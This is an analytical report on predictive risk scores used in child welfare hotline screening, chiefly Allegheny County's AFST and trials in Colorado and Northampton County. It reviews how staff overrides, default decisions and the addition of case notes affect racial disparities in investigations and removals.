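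The correction reversed another result. The researchers counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as accurate if neither happened. In the first analysis, the rule was accurate for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion that the score was more accurate. The change in volume probably explains much of the reversal, because this measure tends to favor whoever screens in fewer children. Only about a fifth of the children in the first dataset had either outcome, so screening out every child would have counted as accurate almost 80% of the time.

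### How staff narrowed the gap

Cheng and colleagues point out that staff screened out 22.3% of Black children against the rule, compared with 17.6% of White children. This sounds as if staff were correcting the score in favor of Black families. But these figures are shares of all the children in each group, and the rule flagged more Black children to begin with. The picture changes when the denominator is the children whom staff could have overridden in that direction. (The table uses the first dataset. The paper also gives 29.5% for White children screened in against the rule, but its totals imply 19.5%.)

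| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Flagged but screened out, share of all children | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Flagged but screened out, share of flagged children | 31% | 35% |
| Not flagged but screened in, share of all children | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Not flagged but screened in, share of unflagged children | 45% | 40% |

Staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than White children, whether or not the rule flagged them. If staff had investigated Black children at the same rates as White children with the same flag status, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9. Some of this difference may reflect risk, because flagged Black children tended to have higher scores. About 52% of them qualified for a mandatory alert, compared with 44% of flagged White children. The gap was still smaller than the rule's, mainly because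 staff so often disagreed with the rule for both groups, investigating children it had not flagged and not investigating children it had.

The researchers also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn why they disagreed with the score. Nine of the 13 thought the AFST scored families with a long history with public agencies too high and those with little history too low. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. Another planned to override a low-risk default because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), GroupLens' summary for general readers, quotes a worker who dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier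 because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

Few of the staff described trying to equalize the numbers, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Five caseworkers said they considered a family's race to allow for biased reporting, while others said they did not look at race.

These accounts make it plausible that staff used relevant information that the model lacked or weighted badly. They are weaker evidence about why the gap was smaller. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed staff figures on racial disparities before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have shaped the answers. Also, if flags on Black children more often rest on long agency histories, staff who discount such histories should override a larger share of those flags, but they overrode a smaller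 share.

### The county's reply

Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told the Associated Press that the county would never use the tool on its own and that she doubted any county would fully automate these decisions. In its 2024 research summary, the department argues that the tool's effects should be judged against the methods an agency would otherwise use. In Allegheny, the alternative is screeners working without the tool.

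Comparing the racial gap before and after the launch is the right way to judge whether the county should have introduced the score. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the launch and 7.1 afterward, both far below the simulated rule's 17.9 points. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as the kinds of referrals coming in, but comparing staff decisions with a simulated rule cannot show an effect of the score at all. Saying that staff "reduced" the algorithm's disparity treats a policy the county never adopted as the starting point. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have continued to decide largely as they had before.

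The simulated rule shows what would happen if an agency stopped letting people decide. Cheng and colleagues knew that the county did not intend this, but some critics fear that an agency might automate screening to save money. The result also matters for partial automation, because making defaults harder to override moves decisions closer to the rule, which in Allegheny has a larger racial gap than workers' decisions do.

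The most direct way to test how seeing a score affects staff decisions is to show it for some referrals and withhold it for others at random. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) did this with supervisors in Northampton County, who remained free to disagree with the score, and found no evidence that access to it widened racial disparities. *Better Together?* reports a field experiment in which access reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype. If so, the gap can narrow because staff respond differently to the same score depending on the child's race.

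### When the screen showed the wrong score

A technical fault in Allegheny provided an unplanned test of whether screeners follow mistaken scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros when the software calculated a score, so the score could leave out, for example, a family's earlier contact with child protection. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. Accounts differ on how long the fault lasted. Cheng and colleagues date its end to December 2017, but the county told the Associated Press that it had affected scores for more than two years.

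*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) recalculates the correct scores for 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, some from before the launch, and compares them with the scores screeners saw. If screeners had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have screened in the same share of referrals at a given displayed score, whether that score was right or wrong.

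Workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Later decisions suggest that these judgments were sound. Among the referrals screened in from this range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, but only 15% of the others.

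Screeners were less successful at catching scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated overestimated referrals much like correctly scored ones. When the software displayed a mandatory alert, they screened in 66% of referrals for investigation overall, and 57% of those that should not have had an alert. In a 2022 follow-up, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers found a slight tendency to follow mistaken scores when screening out required a supervisor's approval. Failing to catch scores that are too high is the more worrying error for anyone who thinks the AFST exaggerates the danger to Black children.

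The fault was also easier to catch than bias would be. Screeners could still see the correct records in the county's database, and they had learned to read those records before the AFST existed. But if police had jailed a father unfairly, the booking would raise the score, and a screener who checked the database would find the same booking. The study is therefore good evidence that screeners can correct for missing data, but it provides little evidence about whether they can correct for records that are complete and unfair.

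After the launch, the screening rate for referrals that qualified for a mandatory alert rose from 58% to 71%. The alert applied to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children, so an equal 13-point rise in both groups would by itself have widened the overall gap by about 1.5 points. The rate actually rose slightly more for White children. The follow-up also found no sign that staff overrode the score differently by race.

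These results may not last as staff leave. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* asked whether people hired after the launch would be as independent, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, suggests that they might not be. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. The study found no evidence that this difference varied by the child's race. But if the scores alone would produce a wider racial gap than the staff's decisions do, staff who follow the scores more closely could widen the gap even if they respond to them the same way for children of every race.

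### What caseworkers say about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The transcripts captured staff's reasoning at the time, which records of decisions cannot show and people interviewed years later may misremember. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals, for an average of about 12 minutes each. The county randomly assigned some of the teams to see a score from 1 to 20, which predicted the chance of removal within two years. These teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the referral and reached an initial decision.

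When the score agreed with that decision, the teams accepted it ("sounds about right") and moved on. The researchers found nobody who questioned a score that confirmed the team's view. The teams had little use for mid-range scores. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number," and another called such scores "useless." The display also showed the removal rate for each score, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

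Extreme scores got more attention, but a team that disagreed with one usually found a reason to dismiss it. Caseworkers said the model relied too much on a family's past, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team screened out a neglect referral despite a score of 19, and a caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school. Some explanations were mistaken about how the model worked, as when staff attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which it did not use.

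Only two scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a decision. Both times the team had planned to screen out the referral but decided to look further. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the screening decisions. But the sample was small, and the margin of error is wide enough that a child with a score of 15 could have had almost twice the odds of an investigation as a child with a score of 5. The lack of a clear association is also more surprising than the researchers suggest, because if the teams and the model were both detecting danger, the teams' decisions should have tended to match the scores even if the teams had never seen them.

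The researchers recorded the meetings soon after the county introduced the tool, and staff knew they were being observed. The county did not require teams to follow any score and had no equivalent of Allegheny's mandatory alerts. This difference may be one reason the AFST had a more visible effect on decisions.

The study did not compare how teams responded to scores for Black and White children. But if staff ignore middling scores, the score influences decisions only at the extremes, where the racial groups differ most. In Allegheny's corrected data, 22% of Black children and 26% of White children had a score in the middle band, from 10 to 14, but only 10% of Black children had a low score, compared with 24% of White children. Staff who respond to high scores but not to low ones, as in the two Douglas County cases, would add investigations mostly for Black children, who more often have high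 scores, and would not remove any for White children.

### Recording overrides

So that its decisions can be audited, the agency should save exactly what the screener saw, because a score recalculated later may be different. Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores, so some of the apparent disagreements may have been staff following a score that a fault had distorted. For referrals under one of Allegheny's protocols, the record should show the notice and its default decision as well as the underlying score.

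The record should also include the recommendation the caseworker made before seeing the score. In Allegheny, caseworkers already make one before they run the AFST. With it, an auditor could distinguish screeners who changed their decision because of the score from those who would have screened in the family anyway. The recommendation would not be fully independent of the score, because experienced staff can guess what the score will be, as teams in Douglas County sometimes did aloud.

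The case record lists the score, followed by the supervisor's final decision, the reason for any override, and who made each decision. The reason matters because staff may follow a default without agreeing with it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the AFST or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. A low override rate could therefore mean that the scores are good or that overriding them is too much trouble.

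The auditor can then calculate two override rates for each race: the share of flagged children whom staff screened out and the share of unflagged children whom staff screened in. It is better to compare children with the same displayed score, because flagged children can vary widely in risk. If staff screened out 20% of White children with a score of 18 but only 10% of Black children with that score, the auditor would have found a disparity that no test of the model could detect.

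If the score exaggerates the danger to Black children, staff who override it equally often for Black and White children will still pass on some of the exaggeration. The auditor should therefore also check what happened after the overrides, for instance by comparing later hospital injuries among the Black and White children whom staff screened out despite a high-risk default. A higher injury rate among the White children would suggest that staff were too quick to dismiss warnings about them, unless the two groups used hospitals differently.

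## What happened to disparities where scores were introduced

Researchers study a score's effect on racial gaps by comparing different referrals, because nobody can observe staff deciding the same referral both with and without a score. In Allegheny County, they compared referrals from before and after the AFST launched. In Larimer County, Colorado, and Northampton County, Pennsylvania, they randomly chose which families' scores staff would see.

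### How the comparisons work

Suppose a county investigates 50% of referrals involving Black children and 40% of those involving White children. After it introduces a score, the rates are 47% and 42%. The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 5, and a difference-in-differences estimate attributes the 5-point fall to the score:

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − White rate after) − (Black rate before − White rate before)

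The method accounts for anything that changes both rates by the same amount, such as a budget cut that leaves fewer investigators. It assumes that the gap would have stayed at 10 points without the score. If the county had trained its screeners to recognize racial bias in the month it introduced the score, the estimate of the score's effect would also include the effect of the training.

In Allegheny the score applied to both Black and White families, whereas most studies of this kind compare a group affected by the change with one that is not. The method can therefore show whether the score affected Black and White families differently, but not whether it made either group better off.

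Random assignment avoids the need to assume how the racial gap would have changed without scores. If a computer randomly chooses which families get a score, budget cuts and training affect both groups alike, so researchers can compare the racial gap between the two groups. A trial can still underestimate the effect if seeing scores for some families changes how staff think about the rest.

A trial also needs enough children of each race. Suppose 5% of the 4,000 children in a trial are Black, and staff investigate 40% of all the children. The estimated change in the racial gap would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or more after accounting for siblings. The trial could therefore fail to detect a doubling of the 10-point gap.

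### The screening gap in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 general protective services referrals, which mostly allege neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. They excluded families with a case already open and referrals from truancy courts, and ended the sample there so that the pandemic would not affect the follow-up. The margins of error below come from their published standard errors.

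| Black–White gap | Before the AFST | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in, all referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 | −4.8 to −1.9 |
| Screening in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 | −4.6 to −1.6 |
| Removal within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 | −3.5 to +0.1 |

The second row compares referrals that have the same score from the latest version of the model and similar allegations, callers and children. It covers only 2013 onward because the county could not calculate comparable scores for earlier referrals.

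The screening gap narrowed most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where it started at 9.2 points and fell by 6.0. Most of these referrals came under the high-risk protocol, which screens them in unless a supervisor overrides it. The unwarranted disparity, which compares children with the same potential for future maltreatment, fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2, and it also fell most among high-risk referrals.

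In the year-by-year results, the screening gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, though not fully, so the average drop of 3.3 points probably overstates the reduction by 2019. The reduction persisted among high-risk referrals, so the rebound came mainly from referrals with lower scores, for which screeners usually saw a number without a recommendation. This suggests that the default decision had a more lasting effect than the number did.

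The start of the narrowing is also uncertain. The annual figure for 2016 includes seven months before the August launch, and the gap was already unusually small from April to June. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend before the launch, but if the gap began to narrow in the spring, something other than the score started it.

Other researchers found less change in the same county. In Cheng and colleagues' corrected data, the gap after the launch was only 0.7 points smaller than in the 19 months before it. They counted children instead of referrals, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues. In the follow-up to their study of Allegheny's mistaken scores, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) concluded that the launch had not changed disparities.

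The choice of baseline may explain some of the disagreement. Rittenhouse and colleagues' main comparison goes back to 2010. If the gap was wider in those early years, the fall after 2016 would look larger than it does against the months just before the launch. However, their annual results use 2015 as the baseline and still show a significant drop.

Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the score made screeners more consistent. They calculated a racial gap for each of 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after the launch. Some screeners had very large gaps before, and the gaps varied much less afterward. Part of the earlier variation may have been chance. A screener with 10 calls about Black children and 10 about White children could easily show a gap of 40 points while treating everyone alike. If screeners had handled fewer calls before the launch, their gaps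 would have varied more for that reason alone.

### The gap in removals

The AFST can affect removals only by changing which families the county investigates. To separate its effect from other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues used referrals alleging abuse as a comparison, because the county must investigate all of them.

The table shows how the share of referrals that led to a removal within three months changed after the launch, in percentage points. It covers 2015 to 2019 because the county had deleted older abuse referrals. The figures are the researchers' estimates without adjustments for the type of referral.

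| | White children | Black children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals (score used) | +0.5 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Abuse referrals (score not used) | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Difference | 0.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 |

Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. The adjusted estimate is that the gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. This is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to the gap closing completely.

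The estimate is also larger than the change in screening can easily explain. About 9% of the neglect referrals the county investigated led to a removal within three months. If the referrals behind the 3.3-point change in the screening gap had led to removals at the same rate, the gap in removals would have fallen by about 0.3 points. Even at three times that rate, it would have fallen by only about 0.9 points.

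Removals of White children did not increase relative to abuse referrals. They would have increased if the score had narrowed the gap further by replacing low-risk investigations of White families with high-risk ones. Much of the 1.7 points may therefore come from chance, or from a change in how investigators and courts handled neglect cases involving Black children. The comparison with abuse referrals accounts only for changes that affected both abuse and neglect cases, so it does not rule this out.

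The estimate is smaller than the 73% reduction in the removal gap that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services has publicized, which comes from an earlier, 2023 draft of the same study. The draft considered removals only among families the county had investigated, which may account for some of the difference.

### Whether screeners missed fewer children

A smaller gap could leave Black children less safe if it came from ignoring danger to them. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that this did not happen, because false positives and false negatives both became less common for Black and White children. They count a referral as a false negative if the county screened it out and then removed a child within six months. False negatives fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals for White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children.

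These figures appear to be shares of all referrals, so they can fall simply because the county removes fewer children. Removals after abuse referrals did become rarer. The county investigates all abuse referrals, so the researchers' "false positive" figures for them are the shares not followed by a removal. Those figures imply that the share followed by a removal within six months fell by about a quarter for White children, from 5.8% to 4.3%, and by about a fifth for Black children, from 10.7% to 8.6%. The score could not have caused this decline. False negatives among neglect referrals fell by less, 22% for White children and 11% for Black children, so a general decline in removals might account for all of the improvement. This explanation is uncertain too, because the share of abuse referrals that led to a removal within *three* months did not fall.

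The results for unnecessary investigations are somewhat stronger. The share of neglect referrals that the county investigated without substantiating any allegation fell by 18% for both groups, while the same share for abuse referrals rose. But this pattern would also have appeared without better screening if investigators had become stricter about substantiating abuse and more willing to substantiate neglect.

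When the researchers counted any investigation without a removal as a false positive, the share of false positives rose among high-risk referrals and fell among the rest. They argue that this trade-off probably benefited families, because an investigation can lead to useful services and a missed child may suffer serious harm. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the additional high-risk investigations helped anyone.

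All of these results rely on removal or substantiation as the sign of harm. The researchers acknowledge that removal decisions can be biased, but argue that launching the AFST probably did not change how often the county got them wrong. Even if that is true, the study cannot show whether the Black children whom the county would have removed before the launch were safe at home.

Two of the three authors built the AFST and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, along with their interests in a data consulting company. Other researchers can ask the county for the same data, so an independent team could check the results.

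### The evaluations that the county commissioned

Allegheny County also paid Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) projected the trends from before the launch forward and compared them with the actual results from the next 17 months. Rittenhouse and colleagues summarize the results as suggesting that screeners chose more accurately which families to investigate, especially among White families, though the study had limited power to detect changes. The evaluation also reports a possible slight decrease in accuracy on another measure.

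Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary on the research, says the results were disappointing for people who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy, but also did not support critics' fears that racial disparities in investigations would widen.

For the second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 20,000 referred between late October 2019 and March 2021. They adjusted for each child's age, sex, race and risk score, among other things. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of their work, gives the changes in the racial gaps:

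| Outcome | Share of the gap closed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32% | No |
| Opening a case | 92% | Yes |
| Removal within six months | 100% | No |

The two periods are more than three years apart, and about a year of the later one fell during the pandemic, when school closures changed which children came to the county's attention. Abuse referrals again help separate the score's effect from these other changes. Among them, the gap in case openings narrowed by only 15%, which suggests that the pandemic and county-wide policies do not explain all of the 92% narrowing. Abuse referrals can't provide the same check for investigations, because the county must investigate all of them.

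The county's summary describes a "striking alignment" between these results, a draft of the Rittenhouse study and an early version of the Colorado trial. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because two of the three studies concern the same tool in the same county and rely partly on the same referrals from before the launch. The percentages also don't show how imprecise some of the estimates are, so a gap can appear to close by 100% when the data are too noisy to establish that it closed at all.

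### Fewer Black families or more White families?

A racial gap can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black families or more White families. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that opposes many child removals, accused Allegheny County of the latter. It argued on its blog that a county misses the point if it narrows the gap by "ensnaring more white children in the system instead of fewer children of color" (NCCPR, 2019).

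The objection does not fit the overall results that Rittenhouse and colleagues report for 2010 to 2019. Before any adjustments, the share of White referrals that the county investigated fell by 0.7 percentage points after the launch, a change that could be due to chance, while the share of Black referrals it investigated fell by 4.0 points. The gap therefore narrowed entirely because the county investigated a smaller share of Black referrals.

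The objection applies better to the high-risk referrals. The county became more likely to investigate White families with scores of 18 to 20, and the gap at those scores narrowed because the rate for Black families did not rise as much. The overall investigation rate for White families hardly changed, so the county must have become less likely to investigate White families with lower scores.

It may also fit the later period better. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that the chance of an investigation rose by 2 points overall between 2015–2016 and 2019–2021. If half of the children were Black, and the gap started at 10 points and fell by 32%, the rate would have risen by 3.6 points for White children and 0.4 points for Black children. The gap would have narrowed only because more White families were investigated.

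These figures are rates, but NCCPR objects to the number of children the system draws in. The county received about a quarter more neglect referrals a month in 2015–2019 than in 2010–2014. The number of families it investigated could therefore have risen in both groups even as the rates fell, but the rise would have come from more reports, not the score.

Investigating more high-risk White families in Allegheny may have protected children whom screeners used to overlook. In Michigan, Baron, Doyle and colleagues found signs that the agency was leaving some White children in dangerous homes, and Allegheny may have been making the same mistake. But if the extra investigations mostly reached safe families, the county reduced the disparity by spreading the harm of unnecessary investigations more evenly. The Allegheny studies cannot distinguish these possibilities because they do not measure how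 investigations affected the children.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?*, the field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, measured harm with hospital records. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer. Like the AFST, the county's score ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, and its developers came from the same research center. The score used past child welfare records but not the new allegation.

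Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. For families in the treatment group, a team member could look up the score after the allegation had been read aloud. For the others, the screen showed no score. The researchers randomized households and kept each one in the same group if it was reported again, which matters because many families are. By contrast, a trial in Douglas County, Colorado, randomized which teams saw scores on which days, so a family reported repeatedly was likely to end up with a score at some point, which blurred the comparison.

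No score triggered a default decision. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where it was available, and probably looked at it in some of the others.

The analysis covered 4,681 children. Those in the treatment group had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, although the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). A combined index of injuries, emergency visits and other possible signs of maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more children overall, or more of those with high scores.

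Grimon and Mills conclude that teams chose better among the families they reviewed when they had the score. The children they screened out had fewer signs of harm later, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they screened in. Meeting notes show that teams with the score more often discussed custody, siblings and recent changes in the family, which may partly explain the better choices. They may have done so because the score had already summarized the family's history.

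The evidence on race is much weaker, because only 170 of the children (3.6%) were Black. Without the score, teams were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With it, the gap was 13 points smaller, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of 34 points to an increase of 8. The trial therefore cannot rule out that access to the score widened the gap.

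The result was clearer for children with below-average scores, among whom the gap was about 43 points without the score and 2 points with it. The margin of error for this reduction is very wide, from 5 to 75 points. The reduction was not statistically significant when the researchers used the full range of scores, as they had planned before the trial, or when they added hospitals' records of race.

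The county had no recorded race for 29% of the children, and the main analysis counts them as not Black. These children were much less likely to be investigated, possibly because workers record race when they meet a family. Counting them as not Black would therefore exaggerate the gap between Black children and everyone else. Among low-scoring children whose race was recorded, the gap without the score was 24 points instead of 43. The estimated reduction in the gap was still about 42 points, which is larger than the gap and a sign of how imprecise these estimates are.

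In Colorado the racial gap narrowed among low-scoring children and did not change among high-scoring ones, whereas in Allegheny it narrowed most at the highest scores. The default decisions may explain the difference. In Allegheny a high score led to an investigation for both Black and White families unless a supervisor intervened. In Colorado the score only informed the team's decision, and a low score may have reassured workers who would otherwise have worried about a Black child.

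Grimon and Mills found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams investigated less often, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Access to the score appeared to reduce the gap in hospital-recorded harm between Black children and others by 62%, but this result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55).

Allegheny County's 2023 summary describes the Colorado reductions in racial gaps (50% for investigations and 56% for hospital visits) as statistically significant. The February 2026 version of the paper does not support that description of the overall gaps. Grimon and Mills explain in a footnote that a statistical command in earlier versions wrongly produced a highly significant result when they tested the health disparities together.

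### The Northampton trial

In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues tested a score at a different point, when supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals, the researchers randomly determined whether supervisors received a score along with the usual records. According to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models*, Baron described the tool as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, with no instruction to remove a child.

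Giving supervisors access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Fewer reports suggest that children became safer, but reports may also fall simply because more children are in foster care and no longer at home.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Their abstract gives no confidence interval for this result, and a trial of this size could miss a substantial change. If 15% of the referrals involved Black children, half of each racial group had a score, and 5% of all children entered foster care, the margin of error for the change in the racial gap would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. That is as large as the racial gap in three-month removals in Allegheny before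 the AFST, so a trial that measured no change could not rule out that the score had doubled a gap of that size.

A realistic effect could be far smaller than that. If the score raised placements by 5 percentage points among the highest-risk children, and 15% of Black children but only 10% of White children were in that group, the gap would widen by a quarter of a point. Detecting this would take a trial roughly 200 times as large. The researchers could more easily test whether supervisors responded differently to Black and White children with the same high score, but that would not show how much the score changed the overall gap.

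### What the favorable results have in common

| Study | Design | Decision | Default | Sample | Racial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before and after the launch, 2010–2019 | Hotline screening | High scores screened in | 79,725 referrals, half involving a Black child | Screening gap down 3.3 points; removal gap down 1.7, possibly by chance |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 2015–2016 compared with 2019–2021 | Hotline screening | High scores screened in, some low scores screened out | About 51,000 children | Investigation gap down 32%, possibly by chance |
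| Grimon and Mills | Randomized by household | Team screening | None | 4,681 children, 170 of them Black | Investigation gap down 13 points, possibly by chance |
| Baron and colleagues | Randomized | Supervisors' choice of cases for closer scrutiny | None | 4,752 referrals | No evidence of a wider gap |

Staff made the final decisions in all four studies, so the results don't show how automated decisions would affect disparities. In simulations, automated decisions have produced wider racial gaps.

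The scores in all three counties also come from the same research group. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland announced a contract to build Northampton's tool after its researchers had developed those for Allegheny and the Colorado county (CSDA, 2021). All three scores leave out race and predict removal from home. The developers worked closely with each county and trained or consulted its staff. A state that bought a cheaper model and gave its workers little training might get different results.

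All four studies compared the score with decisions that staff made from the ordinary records, and none compared it with a good checklist. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's human services department, told StateScoop that scores like these help workers make less biased decisions than either intuition or older risk assessment instruments. The studies offer some support for her claim about intuition but do not test her claim about older instruments. The comparison with older instruments matters more for most agencies, because most states already use one.

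Only Allegheny had enough Black children for a precise estimate. Before the score was introduced, the county had a large racial gap, and its screeners had no formal way to weigh the records. With the score, its default was to investigate most high-scoring referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues believe this default produced much of the improvement, and they warn other agencies not to assume that a score without one would have the same effect. In a county where staff already investigated Black and White families at similar rates, a default like Allegheny's could widen the gap.

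## Comparing a risk score with and without case notes

The scores in Allegheny and Larimer counties use structured data. A jail booking can show that police arrested a father, but not that he had moved out years earlier. A caseworker's note might show that. Companies now offer child welfare agencies software that processes such notes, and some researchers have suggested adding the notes to risk scores. The result would be a hybrid model, which uses both structured data and case notes.

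The most detailed evidence on how adding case notes affects racial gaps comes from Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*. They added notes to an existing hotline score in an unnamed US county. This slightly narrowed the gap between Black and White children overall, but widened it among children who had notes.

### Why notes could narrow or widen the gap

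Case notes can supply context that a risk score would otherwise lack. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, which discusses Australian records, argues that structured child protection data leave out details such as a child's treatment needs and mental health. The code for an earlier referral is also the same whether the caller was a worried teacher or a vindictive ex-partner. If misleading codes are more common in Black families' records, notes that explain them could lower those families' scores and narrow the racial gap in scores.

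The argument against using case notes in a risk score is that they contain what a worker noticed, believed and chose to write down. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, studied the notes of a child welfare agency in the Midwest and advised against using them for prediction. Investigators' notes consisted largely of perceived risks and impressions, because they still knew little about the family. Some caseworkers described a child's mood on the drive to a visit, while others recorded only the logistics. Inexperienced workers may also leave out their own mistakes.

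A family's request for help can become evidence against them once it is in the case notes. Saxena and colleagues describe a mother who told a caseworker that her home had rodents and that the landlord was slow to send an exterminator. The caseworker called the landlord, but then carried out a home safety assessment that permanently added the new risk to the mother's file. A model that counts words would count the mention of rodents but might not capture the mother's efforts to get rid of them. Notes may also record problems that lasted only a week, such as a child being bullied at school.

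Agencies also write more about the families they watch more closely. According to Saxena and colleagues, several states used to send all parents to a fixed set of services regardless of need, and each service produced more records. If an agency watches Black families more closely and the model gives higher scores to children with longer files, adding case notes would raise Black children's scores.

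Finally, notes can reveal a family's race to a model that does not use race as a variable. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, sleep-related keywords in doctors' notes predicted patients' race or ethnicity, most clearly for Black and White patients, even though sleep has no obvious connection to race.

### How the wording differs by race

Field and colleagues had 3,105,071 notes, written between about 2010 and November 2020 and averaging about 157 words. They classified a referral or case as Black or White if the county's records listed more than half of the people on it as that race. They left out the rest, most of which involved people of mixed or unknown race.

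Referrals about Black families had more words on average than those about White families (1,485 compared with 1,324). But once the county had opened a case, staff wrote more about White families (70 words per day compared with 51).

The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in notes about one group. They compared each word's odds of appearing in that group's notes with its odds in all other notes, and adjusted the result so that rare words would not rank highly by chance. Notes about Black families contained more words about punishment and basic needs, such as "belt," "shelter," "housing" and "bus." Notes about White families contained more words about drugs and mental health, such as "heroin," "methadone," "anxiety" and "therapist," and more mentions of fathers and grandfathers.

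Much of this probably reflects differences in why callers report families, but some of the differences were in wording. Notes about Black families more often used "whooped," while "spanked" appeared in similar contexts but wasn't typical of those notes. Workers often quote the people they interview, with or without quotation marks, so notes about Black families often contain African American English. Other research has found that software for detecting offensive language is more likely to wrongly flag this dialect.

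A model that counts words treats "whooped" and "spanked" as unrelated, even when they describe the same punishment. Suppose the case notes say "whooped" for a Black child and "spanked" for a White child, and only "spanked" is common enough in the training data for the model to learn that it predicts removal. The White child's score would then rise and the Black child's would not. If only "whooped" were common enough, the Black child's score would rise instead. Differences in wording can therefore widen or narrow the racial gap, so researchers have to measure the effect.

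### Turning notes into numbers

Like the AFST, the county's tool gives hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Among the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein had built the AFST and Chouldechova had audited it.

The experiment used referrals that the county had investigated between April 2010 and July 2014, with one record for each child in each referral. The researchers trained their models on 28,769 records and tested them on 14,417 others. No child or referral appeared in both sets. Every record had 818 structured features, the pieces of information that a model uses.

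For each child, the researchers collected notes that were written in the year before the referral, came from earlier cases or referrals, and contained the child's first name. They then removed clients' names and masked other names of people and places. Only 4,133 of the 14,417 test records (29%) had any notes. The others had none, for example because the family had no earlier contact with the agency, the contact was too long ago, or the county had deleted the records.

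The next step was to turn the words into numbers. The researchers used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it appears often in one child's notes and less if it appears in most children's notes. A common version of the formula is:

weight = (times the word appears in the child's notes) × ln(number of children ÷ number of children whose notes contain the word)

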